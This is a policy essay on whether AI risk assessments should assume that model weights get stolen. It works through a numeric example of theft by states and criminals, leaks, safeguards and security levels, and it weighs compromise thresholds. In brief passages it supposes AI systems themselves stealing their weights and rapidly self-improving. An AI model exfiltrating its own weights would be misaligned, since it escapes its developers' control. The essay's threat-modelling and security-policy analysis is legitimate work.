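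More than half of the state's contribution comes from leaks. The state has a 2 per cent chance of stealing the weights and then leaking them, twice the chance that criminals publish them. So even someone who worries only about terrorists and criminals should care about theft by states. In a footnote to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman writes that a sophisticated thief might sell the weights, publish them or store them insecurely, and that the companies "avoid discussing this possibility".

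The table shows how the theft-weighted total responds when one input changes.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 |
| State's chance of theft falls from 10% to 2% | 1.5 |
| Criminals' chance of theft falls from 1% to 0.1% | 2.0 |
| Better filters halve the harm from guarded use | 1.8 |
| State's chance of theft rises to 50% | 6.3 |
| Weights never leak from the state | 1.7 |
| Weights always leak from the state | 4.7 |
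| Public weights would add 300 units, not 30 | 10.4 |

In this example, better defences against the state reduce harm by 0.8 units, more than filters do by halving the harm from guarded use. Better defences against criminals reduce it by less than 0.3 units, because criminals were already unlikely to succeed.

The developer probably knows *R* best, since it can log requests and investigate abuse. It knows much less about what states intend, and because no theft by a state has been confirmed, nobody has data on how often stolen weights would leak. *H* is also very uncertain. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his own views, that Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it felt it could no longer argue convincingly that the danger was small. He says that more than nine months later,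 despite considerable effort, including a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

A security level can help estimate *p* only if someone attaches a probability to it. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, counts a developer as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. Suppose a developer meets that standard against criminals, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a gang makes one serious attempt in a given year. Then *p* is 5 per cent of 20 per cent, or the 1 per cent in the example. But *p* depends heavily on the number of attempts. If gangs made six independent attempts a year, it would be about 26 per cent.

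### The case for assuming theft

There are some decent arguments for the strict assumption, but hardly anyone defends it in print. Even Stein-Perlman, who thinks real assurance of safety would need RAND level 5, considered level 3 appropriate for the models of August 2025.

**A theft cannot be undone.** Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in July 2026 that developers of open-weight models cannot withdraw the weights once they have released them. He worries especially about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defences would take years. A thief who published stolen weights would create the same problem.

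Permanence matters mostly because it makes *H* bigger, and the formula already includes *H*. Regulators certify aircraft that are unlikely enough to crash, even though a crash can't be undone. But permanence also makes it harder to recover from a wrong estimate. If guarded use turns out to be ten times as harmful as expected, the developer can notice and withdraw the model, but if the same is true of public weights, it can't do anything about a copy that is already out. That is a good reason to choose pessimistic inputs for theft, though not to set *p* at 1.

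**Nobody can estimate the chance of theft well.** Even afterwards, it can be hard to establish whether a theft happened. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2026), 14 forecasters gave a 7 per cent chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that OpenAI's models took any of the company's weights during the July attack on Hugging Face. The forecasters may have thought that a theft was unlikely, or that one would be hard to prove.

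Still, a poorly known probability can be well below 100 per cent. In the example, if the state's chance of theft is somewhere between 1 and 50 per cent, the total is between 1.4 and 6.3 units. A cautious assessor could use the top of that range, which is above the limit of 5 but only a fifth of the total for public weights. The range shows that the developer hasn't proved the total is below the limit, which may be all that a supporter of assuming theft needs.

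The top of the range should also be rising, because attacks are taking fewer resources. CyberScoop, reporting on a threat report from Anthropic in September 2026, describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen potential zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a single month. Anthropic found that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. None of this was an attack on a leading model's weights, but a developer that bases *p* on past thefts will probably set it too low.

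**Developers have an interest in low estimates.** A company that finds a high risk may have to delay a product, and outsiders can't easily check its reasoning about theft. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the next capability thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky, who saw this from inside the company, describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. GovAI reports that this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for changing the policy.

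Estimates made in good faith can also be too low. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its risk rating for February 2026 from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its biology classifiers had not been running on its human feedback platforms. The company said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Fixing *p* at 1 would stop a company from understating it. But the pressure Karnofsky describes fell mostly on judgements about capability, which determine *H*. If a dangerous model can't pass, a company has a strong incentive to find that its model isn't dangerous. According to Stein-Perlman, companies denied until mid-2025 that their models had dangerous biological capabilities, and their own test results did not support the denials. Assuming theft would therefore mostly shift the pressure from *p* to *H*. It may still help, because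 governments and independent testers can measure a model's capabilities more easily than they can find out what foreign spies are planning.

The argument that assuming theft would **reward investment in security** works only if a developer can escape the assumption by proving that its defences are good. Under the strict version, the assessor treats the weights as public whatever the developer does, so the total is 31 units whether security is excellent or absent.

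Anthropic's experience suggests that such a security requirement can work, up to a point. Karnofsky credits the old policy with a concerted effort across the company to protect the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. But he worries that this effort displaced less glamorous security work that would have helped against many threats. When the company turned to the next level, which people generally took to mean protection against states, the urgency disappeared because the goal seemed out of reach. He concludes that such requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

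### The case against assuming theft

**The attackers most able to steal the model may need it least.** According to Stein-Perlman, when the leading companies began to say in 2025 that their models might have dangerous biological capabilities, they said the models could substantially help extremists but not states. If so, states, which are the best at stealing weights, already have much of what the model offers. In the invented example, the state's own use of the model therefore causes only 4 units of harm, while public release of the weights causes 30.

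The example shows that leaks weaken this argument a good deal. The argument also assumes that only states can steal the weights. If AI raises the criminals' chance of theft from 1 to 5 per cent, the total rises from 2.3 to 3.5 units, and the increase comes entirely from criminals, who do need the help. A state's gain could also grow as models improve, especially if the models begin to replace the scarce experts that a weapons programme depends on.

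**Safeguards would earn almost no credit.** In the example, filters that halve the harm from guarded use cut the theft-weighted total by more than a fifth, but they cut the total for public weights only from 31 to 30.5. On the second figure, the filters would hardly seem worth paying for. Yet most people who might misuse a model could never steal one, so the filters matter a lot for them.

Experts seem to think that closed access helps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain levels of skill in virology. The experts expected the risk to fall back close to its original level if governments required closed weights and jailbreak safeguards for leading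 models, as well as screening of synthetic DNA orders. An assessment that assumed theft would ignore the requirement for closed weights and safeguards.

It would not ignore the second, though. Screening DNA orders works no matter who holds the weights, so it reduces both *H* and *R*. The assessor can also avoid the problem by setting separate limits for guarded use and for theft. The developer would still need good filters to meet the limit for guarded use, even if the filters did nothing to meet the limit for theft.

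**Few capable models could pass.** Karnofsky sees no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its weights against states within about two years except by pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect is similar. He notes that RAND says level 5 security is not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Even level 5 would not satisfy a strict assumption of theft, so the developer would have to make the model harmless in a thief's hands or not build it.

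Competition makes this worse. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage thinks no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. He also thinks a company acting alone could not sustain a measure that, for instance, slowed its research by half. AI Lab Watch, the blog that published Stein-Perlman's article, also says strong security requires coordination. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

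But this objection is to the consequences of a high estimate, and the estimate could still be right. A company could report that its model would be very dangerous if stolen, say that it can't stop a state from stealing it, and explain why it is going ahead. AI Lab Watch wants companies to do roughly this, by stating what security would be appropriate if they had no competitors and admitting when they fall short. Karnofsky makes a related argument for the new policy, that companies can be honest about risk more easily when doing so doesn't automatically trigger a pause. The objection therefore counts heavily against banning every model that fails, but much less against requiring developers to make the estimate.

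Brundage is also more hopeful than Karnofsky about what security can achieve. Because the weights are so large and so few people need to handle them directly, he compares them to the private keys that secure internet connections. Companies routinely protect those keys even though billions of people rely on them every day. He would reserve the strictest protection for a few models and accept that many algorithmic secrets will leak. He wrote this in early 2025, though, and some of the hardware he hoped for is still unfinished.

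**Open-weight models will soon catch up.** *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of a few months in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder, and Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If a stolen copy is valuable for only six months, the harm from theft in the example halves and the total falls to about 1.7 units. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2024), a lawyer at the think tank, criticised NIST's first draft for neglecting this kind of comparison with what is already available. If regulators assumed theft, a model that failed the test could not be released with open weights either, which would strengthen Jung's complaint that NIST's guidance is hostile to open release.

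But six months is long enough to do a lot of damage. Astral Codex Ten relies on the same six months for reassurance, because closed models' lead could give people time to warn of dangers and prepare defences before open-weight models catch up. An attacker who stole the weights on the first day would have the same capabilities throughout that period. And by the time the stolen model is obsolete, the developer will have a better one, which the thief can come back to steal.

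Supporters of open weights sometimes cite theft as a reason not to rely only on closed models. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that doing so is not inherently safe, partly because closed models "can be breached". According to Astral Codex Ten, the signatories include OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. A company that signed the letter would find it hard to justify leaving theft out of its own risk assessments.

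### Assuming theft only by attackers the developer can't stop

The arguments so far are reasons neither to ignore theft nor to treat every closed model as public. One compromise is to estimate *p* for attackers the developer has shown it can stop, and to assume theft by anyone stronger. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly RAND security level 3, so for them this would mean assuming theft by a capable state.

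In the example, the criminals' contribution stays at 0.3 units but the state's rises from 1 to 10. The total becomes 11.3, over the limit of 5. If the developer could prove that a state had only a 2 per cent chance of stealing the weights, the total would drop to 1.5. Unlike a blanket assumption, this gives companies an incentive to improve security, because the assessed risk falls as soon as they can demonstrate the improvement.

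The weakness of assuming theft is that a state able to steal a model may not try. A milder version assumes that any serious attempt beyond the proven defences succeeds, but still estimates the chance of an attempt. If that chance is 10 per cent, the total returns to 2.3. The gap between 2.3 and 11.3 therefore comes entirely from a judgement about what states want. That judgement should not be left to the company, which profits from a low answer, and intelligence agencies are better placed to make it. Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI developers, and a government could also tell developers what chance of an attempt to use. Without such a figure, developers could sensibly show a regulator both 2.3 and 11.3, so that the regulator can see how much the total depends on the judgement.

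Both versions also need an agreed way of proving security. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't simply demonstrate how secure it is, even if it wants to, so its rivals will suspect it of cutting corners. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft. Companies would need a regulator's authorisation to train any very large model, and the regulator would verify the agreed security measures first. This early check would also cover models not yet on sale. Brundage suggests repeated penetration tests by well-resourced teams.

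Gekker and colleagues, who recommend these tests, disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could gain from several of the paper's recommendations. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but a regulator should be as wary of an auditor's interest in getting more work as of a developer's interest in passing the tests.

### Assuming theft only above a capability threshold

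Another compromise is to reserve the strictest treatment for the most dangerous models. The developers' frameworks that METR compared already take this approach to weight security.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the clearer thresholds, based on a workshop with 20 participants. A developer reaches it when its AI agents could rapidly improve themselves or other systems, for instance within a year, until those systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would have to do this with little human help and less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training. By then, Clymer and colleagues think, developers should be able to stop highly well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing the weights. This is a security requirement,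 so it does not require anyone to assume theft, but it is based on how serious the consequences of a theft would be.

The threshold makes sense given the formula. An ordinary stolen model's advantage fades, but a model that can improve itself might become more dangerous after the theft, and then *H* has no obvious upper limit. Clymer and colleagues call such rapid improvement speculative. But if *H* could be in the thousands of units, even a 1 per cent chance of theft would far outweigh everything else in the example.

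For less capable models, a threshold may not change much. If the imaginary model were a tenth as dangerous in the wrong hands, public weights would add only 3 units, bringing the total to 4, so the model would pass the strictest test anyway. The threshold would mainly save the developer a detailed assessment.

It would also bring back the pressure Karnofsky described, since so much would depend on whether a model had crossed the line. Outside testing would help, as would setting the line low enough that companies didn't regard crossing it as a disaster.

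The harder problem is time. Clymer and colleagues say that most of the safety practices they recommend need over two years of preparation, and AI Lab Watch thinks reaching level 5 in much less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive. A developer that starts preparing only when its tests show that a model has crossed the threshold will therefore have a very dangerous model long before it can protect it from a state. During that period, the developer would have no proven defence against the attackers who matter most, so it would be realistic to assume that they will succeed if they try.
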